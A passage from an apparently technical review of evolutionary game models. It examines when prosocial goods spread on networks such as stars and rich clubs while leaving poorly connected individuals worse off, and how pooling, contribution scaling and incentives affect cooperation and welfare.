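At costs between the two limits, the cooperators first lose ground. But those deep inside the cooperators' territory keep earning from one another, and their wealth grows exponentially, by about 2.6% per time step when the cost is 0.68 of the benefit. This makes wealth rise steeply from the border into their territory, so a cooperator at the border has a richer partner on one side than a defector does. Once the gradient is steep enough, the border starts moving the other way and the cooperators take over. By then, wealth in a population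 that began equal follows a power law, with fortunes of very different sizes.

As in the result on social goods, inequality and the success of cooperation arise together, but the inequality has a different source. Everyone on the ring has the same number of neighbours, so the rich owe their wealth to having cooperated early and among cooperators, not to their position. The model also cannot produce the harm at issue here, because the cost of cooperating is always below the benefit and each cooperator bears a separate cost for every interaction, as with a pp-good. Once everyone cooperates, both sides gain from every interaction. Lee and colleagues name networks with unequal numbers of links as a direction for future work, and both results would be relevant there.

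### Wealth in 46 communities

Data on real households suggest a partly different answer. *Social Network Structure, Wealth, and Wealth Inequality Across Cultures* (Power, Borgerhoff Mulder and colleagues, 2026) covers about 3,500 households in 46 mostly rural communities in 28 countries, including herders, fishers, farmers and hunter-gatherers. Researchers who already worked in each place listed every household's possessions, estimated their value, and asked people whom they turned to for things such as loans, food, help with work and company.

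In almost all the communities, people turned to wealthier households for help more than to poorer ones. Wealthier households also tended to have wealthier partners. The link between a household's wealth and how many sources of help it had was weaker, and depended on how the researchers measured it.

Power and colleagues compared communities and found that wealth was more unequal where the poorer half of households got help from partners who were much poorer than the richer half's partners. Communities with the most unequal numbers of ties did not consistently have the most unequal wealth.

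On a star, wealth inequality comes from an extreme difference in the number of links. The leaves are still very well connected by the measure that Power and colleagues used, because each leaf's only neighbour is the richest individual in the population. The model makes such a population as unequal as it can be, but the communities in which the poor had wealthier helpers were more equal. Power and colleagues suggest that one reason might be that a poor household with a richer one to fall back on can make riskier investments that pay more on average. A link to someone rich then brings help to the poor household, whereas on the star it mostly carries benefits away from the leaf.

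The study does not test the claim about harmful prosociality. It measured accumulated possessions, which depend on land, livestock, wages and property rights as well as on helping. It did not measure what any act of help cost the giver or was worth to the receiver, so it cannot show whether some households would have been better off if no one had helped. The data are also a snapshot, and Power and colleagues make no causal claims. Wealth may attract ties as easily as result from them. The findings are a reason not to use the star to explain why some communities are more unequal than others, but they leave open whether helping makes some people within a community worse off.

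### An experiment with 1,080 people

An experiment can at least fix the costs and benefits. Melamed, Simpson and colleagues (2022), in *Inequality and cooperation in social networks*, recruited 1,080 people online and placed them in 40 networks averaging 27 people, with about four partners each. In each of 19 rounds, participants chose an amount from 0 to 50 units to give, and the same choice applied to all their partners. Every three rounds, they could drop one partner and propose a link to someone new, who could accept or refuse.

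The experimenters varied starting wealth and the value of gifts independently. Participants began either with 1,000 units each or with unequal amounts (Gini coefficient 0.3). A gift was either worth twice the amount given, whoever gave it, or worth more when the giver was richer.

Cooperation was high in all conditions. Over the last four rounds, people in networks that began unequal gave about 3.3 units more than those in networks that began equal. Making wealthier partners' gifts more valuable added about 1 unit, which could easily be chance. This effect was probably small because giving was already close to the maximum. Participants choosing a new partner preferred wealthier ones in all conditions, but about twice as strongly when wealth made a partner's gifts more valuable. The rich then kept more of their links in these networks. The final Gini coefficient was also 0.016 higher there,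 but the evidence for that difference is weak (p = 0.08). Starting from unequal amounts had a much clearer effect, raising the coefficient by 0.044. These differences look small partly because the design left little room for inequality. In simulations of the same set-up, 95% of the Gini coefficients fell between 0.07 and 0.27.

During the game, 15.5% of the participants, or about 167 people, lost all their partners. The risk was highest in the networks that combined unequal starting amounts with more valuable rich partners, although the participants who became isolated there had given more than those who became isolated in other networks.

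Of these studies, this one comes closest to directly observing cooperation that benefits people unequally, but its losers are isolated participants who stop earning, whereas a leaf on the star keeps producing at a loss. In the condition where every gift was doubled, two partners who both gave the maximum both gained, so the game resembled a pp-good with b = 2c, which harms nobody once everyone produces. The networks were also random, without hubs surrounded by people who had no other partners, and participants could leave a bad partner. Testing the claim would require a good with a fixed cost whose benefit each person divides among their partners, a fixed network with hubs, and a comparison with what the same people would have had if nobody had given anything.

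## How far does the result depend on the model's assumptions?

The harm on the star depends on several choices that any such model requires. The most important is how to combine an individual's payoffs from different neighbours. The others are how strongly payoffs affect copying, how often neighbours meet, and who receives each good.

### Adding up payoffs or averaging them

Many network models divide an individual's total payoff by its number of neighbours. McAvoy and colleagues worked out what this does under pairwise comparison (PC) and weak selection. With pp- and pf-goods, selection then never favours producers, whatever the network. With ff-goods it still can, but on a star of N individuals the critical ratio becomes

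(3N² − 4N) / (N² − 8N + 8).

For N = 500 this is 3.04, compared with 0.012 when payoffs add up, and it approaches 3 as the star grows. Extra contributors no longer increase the hub's lead, so the good in the opening example can't spread under weak selection.

The star is only one network, but the same equations give an answer for all of them. Let t_i be the average coalescence time between individual i and a random neighbour, and let s_i be the average coalescence time between two neighbours of i, drawn independently. The equation for coalescence times implies that the average time between i and a position two steps away is 2t_i − 2 − s_i. Putting this into the condition for averaged ff-goods gives

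b × Σ (t_i − 2 − s_i) > c × Σ t_i,

where both sums run over all individuals. Since s_i is never negative, the sum on the left is always smaller than the sum on the right, so the condition can hold only if b > c. Under PC and weak selection, then, no network lets a good with b below c spread once payoffs are averaged. This argument does not cover ff-goods under death-birth (DB) updating.

Averaging payoffs does not protect the leaves, because a leaf has only one neighbour and dividing by one changes nothing. On the star of 500 with b = 4 and c = 1, selection favours producers, and each leaf still loses 0.99 when everyone produces. Whether the population as a whole loses depends on what the average represents. If neighbours only use it to compare one another, individuals still receive the goods in full and the total payoff is 500 × 3 = 1,500. If it is what an individual actually receives,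 the 499 gifts to the hub are worth about 4 to it altogether, and the total payoff is −491.

Maciejewski and colleagues argue for adding up payoffs rather than averaging them. Under averaging, an exchange between the hub and a leaf counts in full for the leaf but only as a small fraction for the hub, so individuals in different positions are in effect playing different games. Adding up keeps the game the same for everyone, though some play it more often. *Public goods games on any population structure* (2024) averages payoffs in its main analysis but calls adding them up more intuitive for real systems.

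The case against adding up payoffs is that interactions take time. Maciejewski and colleagues point out that a hub may not interact with all its neighbours before somebody next reconsiders their behaviour. They simulated a process in which a random individual either starts one interaction or compares itself with a neighbour. Networks with hubs supported more cooperation than regular networks when interactions were few, but the two kinds of network were almost indistinguishable when interactions were frequent. So adding up seems right for money or downloads, which accumulate however many people they come from, while averaging seems better for help that takes up the recipient's time.

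Szolnoki, Perc and Danku (2007), in *Towards effective payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma game on scale-free networks*, moved gradually from adding payoffs to averaging them on networks with hubs. The advantage of these networks for cooperation shrank continuously until they did no better than regular ones. *Evolutionary Games on Networks and Payoff Invariance Under Replicator Dynamics* (2009) proposes a third way of combining payoffs, which produces levels of cooperation between those from adding and averaging. According to *Invasion of cooperation in scale-free networks* (2014), the gap between adding and averaging narrows as the average number of neighbours rises.

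For ff-goods on a star, only full averaging stops the waste at every size, by keeping the critical ratio above 1. Suppose we divide each payoff by the number of neighbours raised to a power a, so that a = 0 means adding up and a = 1 means averaging. For any a between the two, the critical ratio on a large star is close to 3/N^(1 − a), which still falls to zero as the star grows. With a = 1/2, the ratio is 0.14 on the star of 500, and the good worth a tenth of its cost is favoured only once the star has nearly a thousand individuals.

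### Stronger selection and the origin of mutants

The critical ratios apply to weak selection. *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games* reports that in finite populations such results do not generally hold when selection is stronger. McAvoy and Wakeley likewise found in simulations that changing the strength of selection moved the point at which selection switched from favouring producers to opposing them.

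With an ff-good on the star of 500, everyone produces half the time when δ is 0. As δ increases, this share rises to a peak, which McAvoy and colleagues calculated as 64% for b = 0.1 and 66% for b = 2. Both peaks are just short of two thirds because of the hub.

To take over, a type has to hold the hub. One mutant in 500 appears there. Under drift, a mutant in a leaf has roughly a 1 in 500 chance of being copied by the hub before the leaf switches back. Since nearly all mutants appear in leaves, the two routes contribute about equally. With b = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, a producing leaf among non-producers has a payoff only 1.1 below the hub's, which reduces its chance of being copied by about a tenth. A non-producing leaf among producers has a payoff 48.8 below the hub's, which makes its chance about 130 times smaller. Producers can therefore reach the hub by either route, while non-producers effectively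 have to start there. Either type usually wins once it has the hub, so the odds are close to 2 to 1 in favour of producers, and their share is close to two thirds.

If δ rises much further, the cost of 1 begins to matter. A producing leaf's payoff is then too far below the hub's for the hub to copy it, and a new producer at the hub earns too little for many leaves to copy it, so the producers' share of the time falls.

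This explanation assumes that a mutant is equally likely to appear anywhere, but where mutants appear can matter more than the strength of selection. Maciejewski and colleagues consider mutations that are errors in copying, so they appear only where copying takes place. When everyone produces and the hub is rich, a leaf that looks at the hub almost always copies it. When nobody produces, it does so only half the time. Non-producer mutants are therefore almost twice as common as producer mutants. However, a rich hub hardly ever copies anybody, so almost all non-producer mutants appear in leaves, where they fail to spread. On the star of 500 with b = 0.1, c = 1 and δ = 0.1, the two effects together raise the share of time with everyone producing from 64% to about 98%.

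Weak-selection results can also mislead in the other direction. McAvoy, Rao and Hauert (2021), in *Intriguing effects of selection intensity on the evolution of prosocial behaviors*, studied birth-death updating, where the competition to reproduce covers the whole population. Researchers generally believe that, under weak selection, this rule never favours producers on any network. The 2021 study found that selection of intermediate strength can favour them, because there is enough noise for rare mutants to become established and enough selection for them to spread. As on the star, a further increase in δ can undo the effect. Under weak selection, producers do better than non-producers at a given δ exactly when a slightly higher δ would help them more, but this need not hold when selection is stronger.

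McAvoy, Rao and Hauert also defend the exponential weights that turn payoffs into chances of being copied. They prove that, apart from the scale of δ, no other function meets five conditions that they consider natural. One condition is that only payoff differences matter, which is a substantial assumption when selection is not weak. Under weak selection, the common alternatives to the exponential give the same results.

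### Repeated interaction

Neighbours often meet more than once, and people who help can stop helping those who don't. McAvoy and colleagues modelled this with a strategy that never produces competing against tit-for-tat, which produces in the first round and afterwards gives to a neighbour only if that neighbour gave in the previous round. After each round, another follows with probability λ, so there are 1/(1 − λ) rounds on average.

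With an ff-good, a tit-for-tat player checks what fraction of its neighbours produced in the last round. If half of them did, it makes half a good at half the cost and divides it among only the neighbours that produced. McAvoy and colleagues leave out pf-goods here because it is usually impossible to deny one person the benefit of something like a clean environment.

Repetition lowers the critical ratio. Their formula gives these values for ff-goods under PC and weak selection:

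| Average number of rounds | Star with 10 leaves | Regular network of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | never favoured |
| 2 | 0.22 | 2.03 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 1.11 |
| no limit | 0.10 | 1.00 |

On the regular network, reciprocity lets selection favour producers, but only of goods that leave everyone better off. On the star, it widens the range of wasteful goods that can spread. When everyone plays tit-for-tat, everyone always gives, so the payoffs per round are the same as when everyone produces unconditionally. With b = 0.3, c = 1 and two rounds on average, selection on a star with ten leaves now favours a good that gives the hub a payoff of 2 and each leaf −0.97 per round.

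Tit-for-tat fails to protect the leaf because it responds only to whether the other side gave, not how much. A leaf gives the hub its whole good and gets a tenth of the hub's good in return, and tit-for-tat counts this as mutual cooperation. The same happens on the network of 379 scientists under imitation updating (IM). There, an ff-good must have b/c above 2.57 to spread in one-off interactions, but with enough repetition, selection can favour goods with b below c.

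McAvoy and colleagues identify a class of behaviour that cannot do this kind of harm. They call a behaviour "pairwise mutually beneficial" if, for every pair of individuals, each gets at least as much from the other as it gives up for the other, and somebody gets more. Because nobody loses in any relationship, nobody's total can be negative. They prove that selection favours tit-for-tat for every behaviour of this kind, provided λ is close enough to 1.

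With a pp-good, both sides of every link gain whenever b > c. With an ff-good, whether they do also depends on the network. An individual with k neighbours spends c/k on each of them and gets b/m back from a neighbour that has m neighbours. Both sides of every link therefore gain only if b/c is at least as large as the largest ratio m/k between two linked individuals. That ratio is 1 on a regular network, 10 on the star with ten leaves and 167.5 on the rich club with a core of 6 and a periphery of 1,000. On the star with ten leaves, unlimited repetition lets selection favour any ff-good with b/c above 0.1, but the hub and leaf both gain from the exchange only if b/c is above 10.

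### Who receives the good

Under weak selection, the critical ratio is the same whether an ff-producer divides its good equally among its neighbours or gives all of it to one random neighbour. McAvoy, Rao and Hauert show that the two cases can behave completely differently under stronger selection.

Suppose one individual has a payoff of 1 for certain and another has a payoff of 10 with probability 1/10 and otherwise 0. Under PC with δ = 0.01, a neighbour with a payoff of 0 that compares itself with either one copies it with probability 0.5025. With δ = 1, the neighbour copies the first with probability 0.73 and the second with probability 0.55. When δ is large, occasional large gifts increase the chance of being copied less than steady small ones with the same average, because that chance cannot exceed 1.

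Producers may also give only to fixed recipients. In *Personalised strategy of allocating social goods in structured populations*, Meng, Cornelius and colleagues (2025) let each producer give b to each of its chosen recipients, at a cost of c per recipient, under a rule like DB. They drew the recipients at random 10,000 times on networks of 20 individuals with six neighbours on average. The critical ratio tended to be lowest when everyone had a single recipient and was highest when everyone gave to all their neighbours.

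Meng and colleagues then searched for the best recipient for each individual. In the best arrangements, individuals with few neighbours gave to well-connected ones, and vice versa. Gifts to a hub make others more likely to copy it, as on the star. But if hubs gave to one another, a producing hub would also enrich a non-producing rival. A simple rule does almost as well as the full search: an individual gives to its best-connected neighbour if it has fewer than N/(4ξ) neighbours, and to its least-connected neighbour otherwise. Here N is the population size, and ξ is the average of the squared number of neighbours divided by the square of the average number. In a population of 100 with ξ = 2, the threshold is 12.5 neighbours.

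This arrangement makes cooperation easier to establish, but it can leave some individuals worse off however large b is. If each of N producers gives one whole good to one recipient, anyone who is nobody's favourite receives nothing and loses c. There are only N gifts, so everyone can gain only if each individual is the favourite of exactly one other. Concentrating gifts on hubs rules this out. On a star of 500, all the leaves give to the hub and the hub gives to one leaf, so 498 leaves lose c at any value of b. If the hub divided its good equally, the leaves would break even at b = 499c.

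One-way relationships, such as emailing, taking advice from or donating to people who do not do the same in return, raise a similar problem. *Evolution of cooperation with asymmetric social interactions* (2021) proves that cooperation can evolve on networks with such links, and that an intermediate proportion of them helps it most. However, pp-goods lose the guarantee they had on ordinary networks, which depended on each individual receiving from exactly as many others as it gives to. Someone who gives to ten and receives from two has a payoff of 2b − 10c when everyone produces, which is negative if b is less than five times c. The proof that pp-goods need b > c to spread also fails, because an individual who receives from ten others and gives to one can come out ahead even if b is below c. The failure of this proof does not show whether selection ever favours a wasteful pp-good on such a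 network.

Most people also belong to several networks, and someone on the edge of one may be at the centre of another. Suppose 500 people formed 500 stars, with each person the hub of one and a leaf in the other 499. With ff-goods, each person's total payoff would be 500(b − c). Overlapping networks can therefore spread the gains so that nobody loses if b > c, but they only spread the loss if b < c.

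The model also simplifies the goods. McAvoy and colleagues mention congestible goods, such as a road, which are like a pf-good until too many people use them. Congestion makes little difference on a star. With 500 individuals, the ff- and pf-goods both have a critical ratio of about 0.012, and a good whose benefit per recipient lies between theirs also has a critical ratio between theirs. McAvoy and colleagues also mention goods that become more valuable to each recipient as the number of recipients grows, which can reverse the result. If each leaf on that star gets more than about 165 times b from the hub, selection no longer favours producers under PC, because a producing leaf loses too much whenever the hub does not produce.

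### What people do in experiments

In all these models, hubs help prosocial behaviour spread because others copy them, but experiments with people have given this idea limited support. *How costly punishment, diversity, and density of connectivity influence cooperation* reports that Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues had people play a prisoner's dilemma on square grids and heterogeneous networks, and concluded that heterogeneous networks do not favour cooperation.

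Results on regular networks also offer little support for the models. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, analysed a prisoner's dilemma with 400 players on square grids. Fifteen groups played on a fixed grid, and in ten groups the neighbours changed after every interaction. They noted that recent experiments had found substantially less cooperation than the models predict.

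Han, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Coordination of network heterogeneity and individual preferences promotes collective fairness*, found an effect of hubs, though in a different game. In an ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money, and neither gets anything if the responder refuses. Each group had 24 proposers and 24 responders. In the first stage, partners changed every round, and the researchers identified the six responders who insisted on the highest offers. In the second stage, partners were fixed, and each proposer had four. Either every responder also had four partners, or six responders had seven and the other eighteen had three.

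Offers were lowest when everyone had four partners, higher on the heterogeneous network, and highest when the six demanding responders had the well-connected positions. In that last case, the average offer was 47.9 out of 100, and fewer deals failed. Han and colleagues conclude that network heterogeneity has its full effect only if the right people are at the hubs.

This does not conflict with the finding of Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, because hubs have a different effect in their ultimatum game. A demanding responder with seven partners can refuse seven low offers, which gives seven proposers a reason to be fairer. On the star, the hub influences the leaves by being rich. The worst outcome in the ultimatum game is also zero, so nobody could end up worse off than if nobody had played.

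The experiment is more informative about how people choose. More than 90% of proposers made offers close to the one that would have earned them the most, given their partners' choices in the previous round. If people reasoned like this about a social good, production would stop at once, because an individual who stops producing saves c whatever the others do. Wasteful goods can spread in the model because individuals copy successful neighbours without working out what is best in their own position. A person on the edge of a network who compared producing with not producing would not copy a rich hub.

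How experimenters pay people also matters. Li, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Data-driven evolutionary game models for the spread of fairness and cooperation*, modelled earlier experiments in which participants earned the average over their partners, so that having more partners would not make anyone richer. This makes sense for studying fairness, but it removes the hub's main advantage in the model, so such experiments cannot test whether gains that accumulate at a hub would lead others to copy it.

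The model fixes both the number of individuals and the links between them, which McAvoy and colleagues name as one of its main limitations. If the links could change, a leaf could drop a partner, as participants did in the experiment by Melamed and colleagues. A leaf on the star of 500 that gives up 1 and gets back 0.0002 would lose almost nothing by cutting its only link.

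## Can sharing the gains more evenly undo the harm?

When an ff-good has b greater than c, the total payoff is positive, so on a star the hub gains more than enough to cover all the leaves' losses. McAvoy and colleagues analysed two arrangements that cover the losses this way. In one, every producer sends part of its good to a common pool that everyone shares. In the other, the well-connected members produce larger goods than the rest.

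### A common pool

Suppose each producer still pays c, but gives its neighbours only (1 − θ)b and sends the remaining θb to a pool that all N individuals share equally. If everyone produces, the pool pays everybody θb. On a star, the payoffs are then

- hub: (N − 1)(1 − θ)b + θb − c
- leaf: (1 − θ)b/(N − 1) + θb − c.

Setting the leaf's payoff to zero gives the share at which the leaves break even:

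θ* = ((N − 1)c − b) / (b(N − 2)).

With N = 100, b = 2 and c = 1, this share is 97/196, or about 0.495. The hub then earns 100 and each leaf 0. Without the pool, the hub would earn 197 and each leaf would lose 0.98. The total is 100 in both cases, because the pool only redistributes benefits.

The pool does not help producers spread, because it gives non-producers as much as producers. Adding the same amount to everybody's payoff has no effect on evolution under any of the three update rules. The population therefore evolves as if there were no pool and each producer gave its neighbours a good worth (1 − θ)b at the full cost c. This multiplies the critical ratio by 1/(1 − θ). In the example, the critical ratio rises from 0.062 to 0.123, still far below the actual b/c of 2.

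The pool weakens selection for producers. Under weak selection, their advantage on this star is proportional to (1 − θ)b − 0.062c, so a pool share of 0.495 roughly halves it. A share of 0.96 would lower the hub's payoff to 8.8 and raise each leaf's to 0.92, but would leave less than 1% of the producers' original advantage. At shares above 0.969, selection opposes producers. If everything went to the pool, everyone would earn 1 when everyone produced, but each producer would give up 1 and get back only the same share of its good as everyone else.

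Pooling cannot prevent an ff-good from doing harm when b is less than c. The payoffs add up to N(b − c) whatever the pool share, so at least one individual must end up below zero. On the same star with b = 0.5 and c = 1, a pool share of 0.8 reduces each leaf's loss from 0.99 to 0.60, but selection still favours producers and the population as a whole still loses 50.

The same reasoning works on any network. Let q be the fraction of a whole good that the worst-placed individual receives from its neighbours when everyone produces. For selection to favour producers, the part of the good that goes to neighbours must exceed (b/c)* times c. For the worst-placed individual to break even, the pool must cover whatever its neighbours do not. Some pool share satisfies both requirements if

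b/c > 1 + (1 − q)(b/c)*.

| Network | Update rule | Selection favours an ff-good above b/c = | Nobody loses without a pool above b/c = | A pool can achieve both above b/c = |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star of 500 | PC | 0.012 | 499 | 1.01 |
| Rich club, 6 and 1,000 | PC | 0.28 | 167.5 | 1.28 |
| Rich club, 6 and 1,000 | DB | 55 | 167.5 | 56 |
| 379 scientists | IM | 2.57 | 34 | 3.49 |

On the scientists' network, a suitable pool would therefore protect everyone at about a tenth of the b/c otherwise needed. If a good raises the total payoff by a reasonable margin, the pool removes the harm and selection still favours producers.

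The calculation assumes that every producer contributes the same share to the pool. Suppose a new type of producer bore the same cost but sent less to the pool and more to its neighbours. It would differ from the others only in giving its neighbours extra at no cost to itself. Under weak selection, such a type has the advantage on every network where the critical ratio for ff-goods is positive, including all those in the table. Selection would therefore gradually empty the pool, leaving the poorly connected as they were without it. McAvoy and colleagues compare the pool to a "tax" that an institution might impose, and sharing the gains this way does seem to need an institution that can enforce it. Their calculation does not include the cost of running one.

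### Larger contributions from the core

The second arrangement needs no pool. In a rich club with m core members and n peripheral ones, suppose that each core member produces s goods of the ordinary size, at s times the cost, and still divides the benefit equally among its neighbours. When everyone produces, a peripheral member earns

sbm/(m + n − 1) − c.

In the club with a core of 6 and 1,000 followers, when b = 2 and c = 1, the followers break even only if each core member produces about 84 times as much as a follower. But a core member who produces too much ends up with a loss. McAvoy and colleagues show that for a large periphery, there is a value of s at which neither group has a loss if and only if b is at least c.

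A natural choice is for core members to give in proportion to their number of neighbours, which here means s = 1,005/6 = 167.5. Each core member then gives b/6 to each neighbour at a cost of c/6 per neighbour, just as each follower does with its six neighbours. This is a pp-good, so everybody gains if b exceeds c.

| b = 2, c = 1 | Core member | Follower | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone produces the same amount | 332 | −0.99 | 1,006 |
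| Core members give in proportion to their neighbours | 167.5 | 1 | 2,005 |

Unlike the pool, this arrangement raises the total payoff, because the six core members now produce more than all 1,000 followers together.

Production of pp-goods is also much harder to establish. Under PC, the critical ratio for pp-goods approaches 4m − 1 as the periphery grows, which is 23 for a core of six. With 1,000 followers it is 24.2, compared with 0.28 when everyone produces the same amount. A good with b = 2 and c = 1 has a ratio of only 2, so selection now favours non-producers, and the population spends more time with nobody producing and everyone earning 0. Under DB, selection never favours producers on this club once the core gives in proportion. The costs now fall mainly on the core members, whose high payoffs had led others to copy them.

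McAvoy and colleagues describe the result as a trade-off. If everyone produces the same amount, producers evolve easily, but the periphery ends up worse off. If the core gives back what the periphery puts in, nobody loses, but selection works against producers.

In an intermediate case, core members give followers just enough to break even, which is c/b of the proportional amount. In a large club, the critical ratio under PC is roughly 4m − 1 times the fraction of the proportional amount that the core gives. Selection therefore favours producers if b/c > (4m − 1) × (c/b), or equivalently b/c > √(4m − 1). For a core of six, this threshold is about 4.8, and the exact figure with 1,000 followers is 4.9. With b = 5 and c = 1, selection favours producers, each follower breaks even and each core member earns about 800. The trade-off remains, but it is less severe than it appears from the figure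 of 24.2.

The pool does the same for the followers at a b/c of 1.28. It reduces what core members receive but leaves their costs at c, whereas larger contributions multiply those costs. Larger contributions also need enforcing, because selection on this club favours types whose core members give less, whatever the value of b.

The trade-off arises only when it costs the core more to provide its good to more people. McAvoy and colleagues mention a club in which the core makes radio programmes and the listeners on the periphery donate money. A programme is a pf-good, which costs the same however many people listen, while a donation can be an ff-good. With six broadcasters and 1,000 listeners, each listener receives six whole programmes, and so gains if b is more than a sixth of c. Under PC, the critical ratio is about 0.33, which is above that threshold and only slightly higher than when everyone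 produces ff-goods. Any good that selection favours in this club therefore benefits everybody, without a pool or a tax.

### Redistribution in other network models

Other researchers have studied how to distribute resources on networks, but mostly to increase cooperation. In *Local Wealth Redistribution Promotes Cooperation in Multiagent Systems*, Pinheiro (2018) let individuals share part of their surplus with their nearest neighbours. Cooperation then survived under conditions where only defection had survived before.

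Meng and colleagues had the same aim when they searched for each producer's best recipient, but they also examined the resulting payoffs on a network of face-to-face contacts in an office building, with b = c and everyone cooperating. Payoffs then add up to zero, and well-connected people often gained at others' expense. On sparse networks, giving to the best recipient concentrated wealth among the well connected. On dense ones, it spread wealth towards people with fewer links, because most people there do best by giving to their least-connected neighbour.

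*Combined effect of incentives and coupling in multigames in two-layer networks* (2025) simulates something closer to a tax. In the simulation, 4,096 individuals on a network with hubs played a prisoner's dilemma, and 4,096 on a grid played a public goods game. After each round, every defector lost a fraction α of its payoff, and the cooperators who earned less than their own network's average shared the proceeds. Some individuals were also linked to the other network, so they could see payoffs there and copy its most successful type. The study measured cooperation, average payoffs and inequality, using the Gini coefficient for the last. A higher α generally raised cooperation and lowered inequality. With α = 0.25, cooperation was highest when about a fifth of the individuals were linked to the other network. These links raised cooperation on the grid but reduced it on the network with hubs.

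This tax would not help the leaves of a star. It takes only from defectors, so it collects nothing when everyone produces, which is when the leaves lose most. The simulation also could not show this kind of harm on its network with hubs, because the lowest payoff in its prisoner's dilemma is 0.

Li, Wu and Su (2025), in *Fostering Sustainable Cooperation through Strategic Resource Allocation and Utilization on Social Networks*, reached a conclusion that seems to favour well-connected people. In their model, people belong to several overlapping groups and divide a regular income among those groups. Each group multiplies its contributions and shares the result equally. The players reason ahead instead of copying one another, and they stop contributing if anyone else stops. Li, Wu and Su examine how likely another round must be for everyone to keep contributing their whole income.

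One of their examples has four people and two groups. Persons 2 and 3 belong to both groups, and persons 1 and 4 to one each. Contributions are multiplied by 1.38. If everyone has an income of 1/4 and persons 2 and 3 split theirs evenly between the groups, person 1 puts in 0.25 and gets back 0.23, so full cooperation cannot last. If persons 2 and 3 instead have 1/3 each and the others 1/6 each, person 1 still gets back 0.23 but puts in only 0.167, and full cooperation can last if another round is likely enough.

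Full cooperation was possible on 96.3% of 78,500 random networks of groups when incomes were equal. This rose to 99.8% when the least-connected quarter of the population received only a tenth of all income, and to 100% when individuals also shifted their contributions slightly towards groups with less-connected members.

The study measured only whether full cooperation could last, not inequality, and its first remedy makes incomes more unequal. But the study's condition for full cooperation rules out harm, because people keep contributing only if the others' contributions make up for what they give. Each person therefore gets back at least their own income in every round. The leaves on a star copy the hub, so they have no such guarantee.

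*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* gives the fullest measurements, covering cooperation, average wealth and the Gini coefficient. Its 50 individuals could contribute to pools shared with their neighbours, and anyone who became too poor could no longer contribute. Sharing each pool equally led to almost no cooperation or wealth, because non-contributors received as much as contributors. Sharing in proportion to contributions kept about half the population cooperating, but the Gini coefficient reached about 0.65 because people who had stopped contributing became too poor to start again.

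A program that learned how to divide the pools by trial and error did better than both. On preferential-attachment networks, it brought cooperation close to 100% with a Gini coefficient of about 0.3. The researchers then condensed its behaviour into a simpler rule based on an individual's position in the network, which did almost as well. The rule protects poorly connected individuals from falling into poverty, rewards those with a moderate number of links for contributing, and redistributes the wealth that collects around the hubs. However, the program's objective was average wealth, and none of the three measures shows how many individuals ended up worse off than if nobody had contributed.

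## Do other ways of promoting cooperation also fall short of the best outcome?

When a good costs more than it yields, a population becomes worse off as its members produce more of it. Few models of cooperation work this way, because most assume that the benefit b exceeds the cost c, so a population in which everyone cooperates is always better off than one in which nobody does. Evolution can still miss the best outcome in those models, either because too few individuals cooperate or because the means of getting them to cooperate uses up part of the gain.

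### Too little cooperation

In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck on opposite sides of a snowdrift that blocks the road. Clearing it gives each driver a benefit b and takes effort c, which they split equally if both shovel. With b = 2 and c = 1, two drivers who both shovel get 1.5 each. If only one shovels, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 2. If neither does, both get 0.

A driver therefore does best by shovelling when the other driver won't, and by waiting when the other will. If a share x of a large, well-mixed population cooperates, a cooperator earns 1 + x/2 on average and a defector earns 2x. Cooperators do better when x is below 2/3 and defectors do better when it is above, so selection moves the population towards x = 2/3. At that point everyone earns 1.33 on average, compared with 1.5 if all cooperated.

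The whole loss comes from the one meeting in nine in which both players defect and the road stays blocked. In every other meeting the pair earns a combined 3, however they divide the work. Adding a cooperator always raises the total, unlike adding a producer of a wasteful good, which always lowers it. Everyone in the snowdrift population does at least as well as if no one ever shovelled.

The same kind of loss is more extreme in the well-mixed donation game, where selection removes all producers and the population gets none of the gain from cooperation.

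### The cost of incentives

Rewards and punishments can increase cooperation, but someone has to bear their cost. Han, Duong and Perc (2024), in *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare*, modelled 50 players in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. In this game, a player earns more by defecting whatever the other player does, but two cooperators earn more than two defectors. With peer incentives, players give up some of their own payoff to reward or punish others. With institutional incentives, an outside body bears the cost. For both types, Han, Duong and Perc compared the level of cooperation with social welfare, the total payoff minus the cost of the incentives.

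Punishment often led to more cooperation than reward but lower welfare. The results for institutional incentives depended on their efficiency, which is how much one unit of spending changes the target's payoff. With rewards of efficiency 0.7, welfare was highest when about 50% of the population cooperated. With punishment of efficiency 3, it was highest at about 80%. Beyond these levels, the spending needed to increase cooperation exceeded the benefit. The misalignment between cooperation and welfare persisted across different mutation rates, strengths of selection and games.

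Reward and punishment waste money in different ways. In *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment*, Nguyen and colleagues give the welfare of a population playing the donation game with i producers among N individuals. If the institution spends θ on each target with efficiency a, welfare is

- with reward: i(b − c − (1 − a)θ)
- with punishment: i(b − c) − (N − i)(1 + a)θ.

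A reward goes to a producer, so the population loses only the part lost in the transfer. Punishment leaves the population worse off by both the money spent on it and the damage done to the target.

Among 50 individuals with b = 2 and c = 1, producers trail non-producers by 1.04 without incentives. A reward or punishment that changes its target's payoff by 1.2 would slightly more than offset this gap. With efficiency 0.7, the reward uses 1.71 units of payoff per producer, of which 0.51 is lost. With efficiency 3, the punishment uses 0.40 per non-producer and destroys another 1.20 of the target's payoff.

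| Producers among 50 | Total payoff without incentives | Welfare with reward | Welfare with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4.9 | −54 |
| 25 | 25 | 12.1 | −15 |
| 40 | 40 | 19.4 | 24 |
| 50 | 50 | 24.3 | 50 |

Rewards use more resources as more individuals produce, and the institution has to keep providing them after everyone does. Punishment uses a great deal of resources while non-producers are common, but none once they are gone. In this example, punishment is the better option when at least 38 of the 50 individuals produce.

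### Is reward better for welfare than punishment?

The ranking changes with the number of producers, so a comparison depends on which states of the population it includes. Nguyen and colleagues add up welfare over the mixed states, from when a mutant appears until one type takes over. They leave out the time when everyone is the same type.

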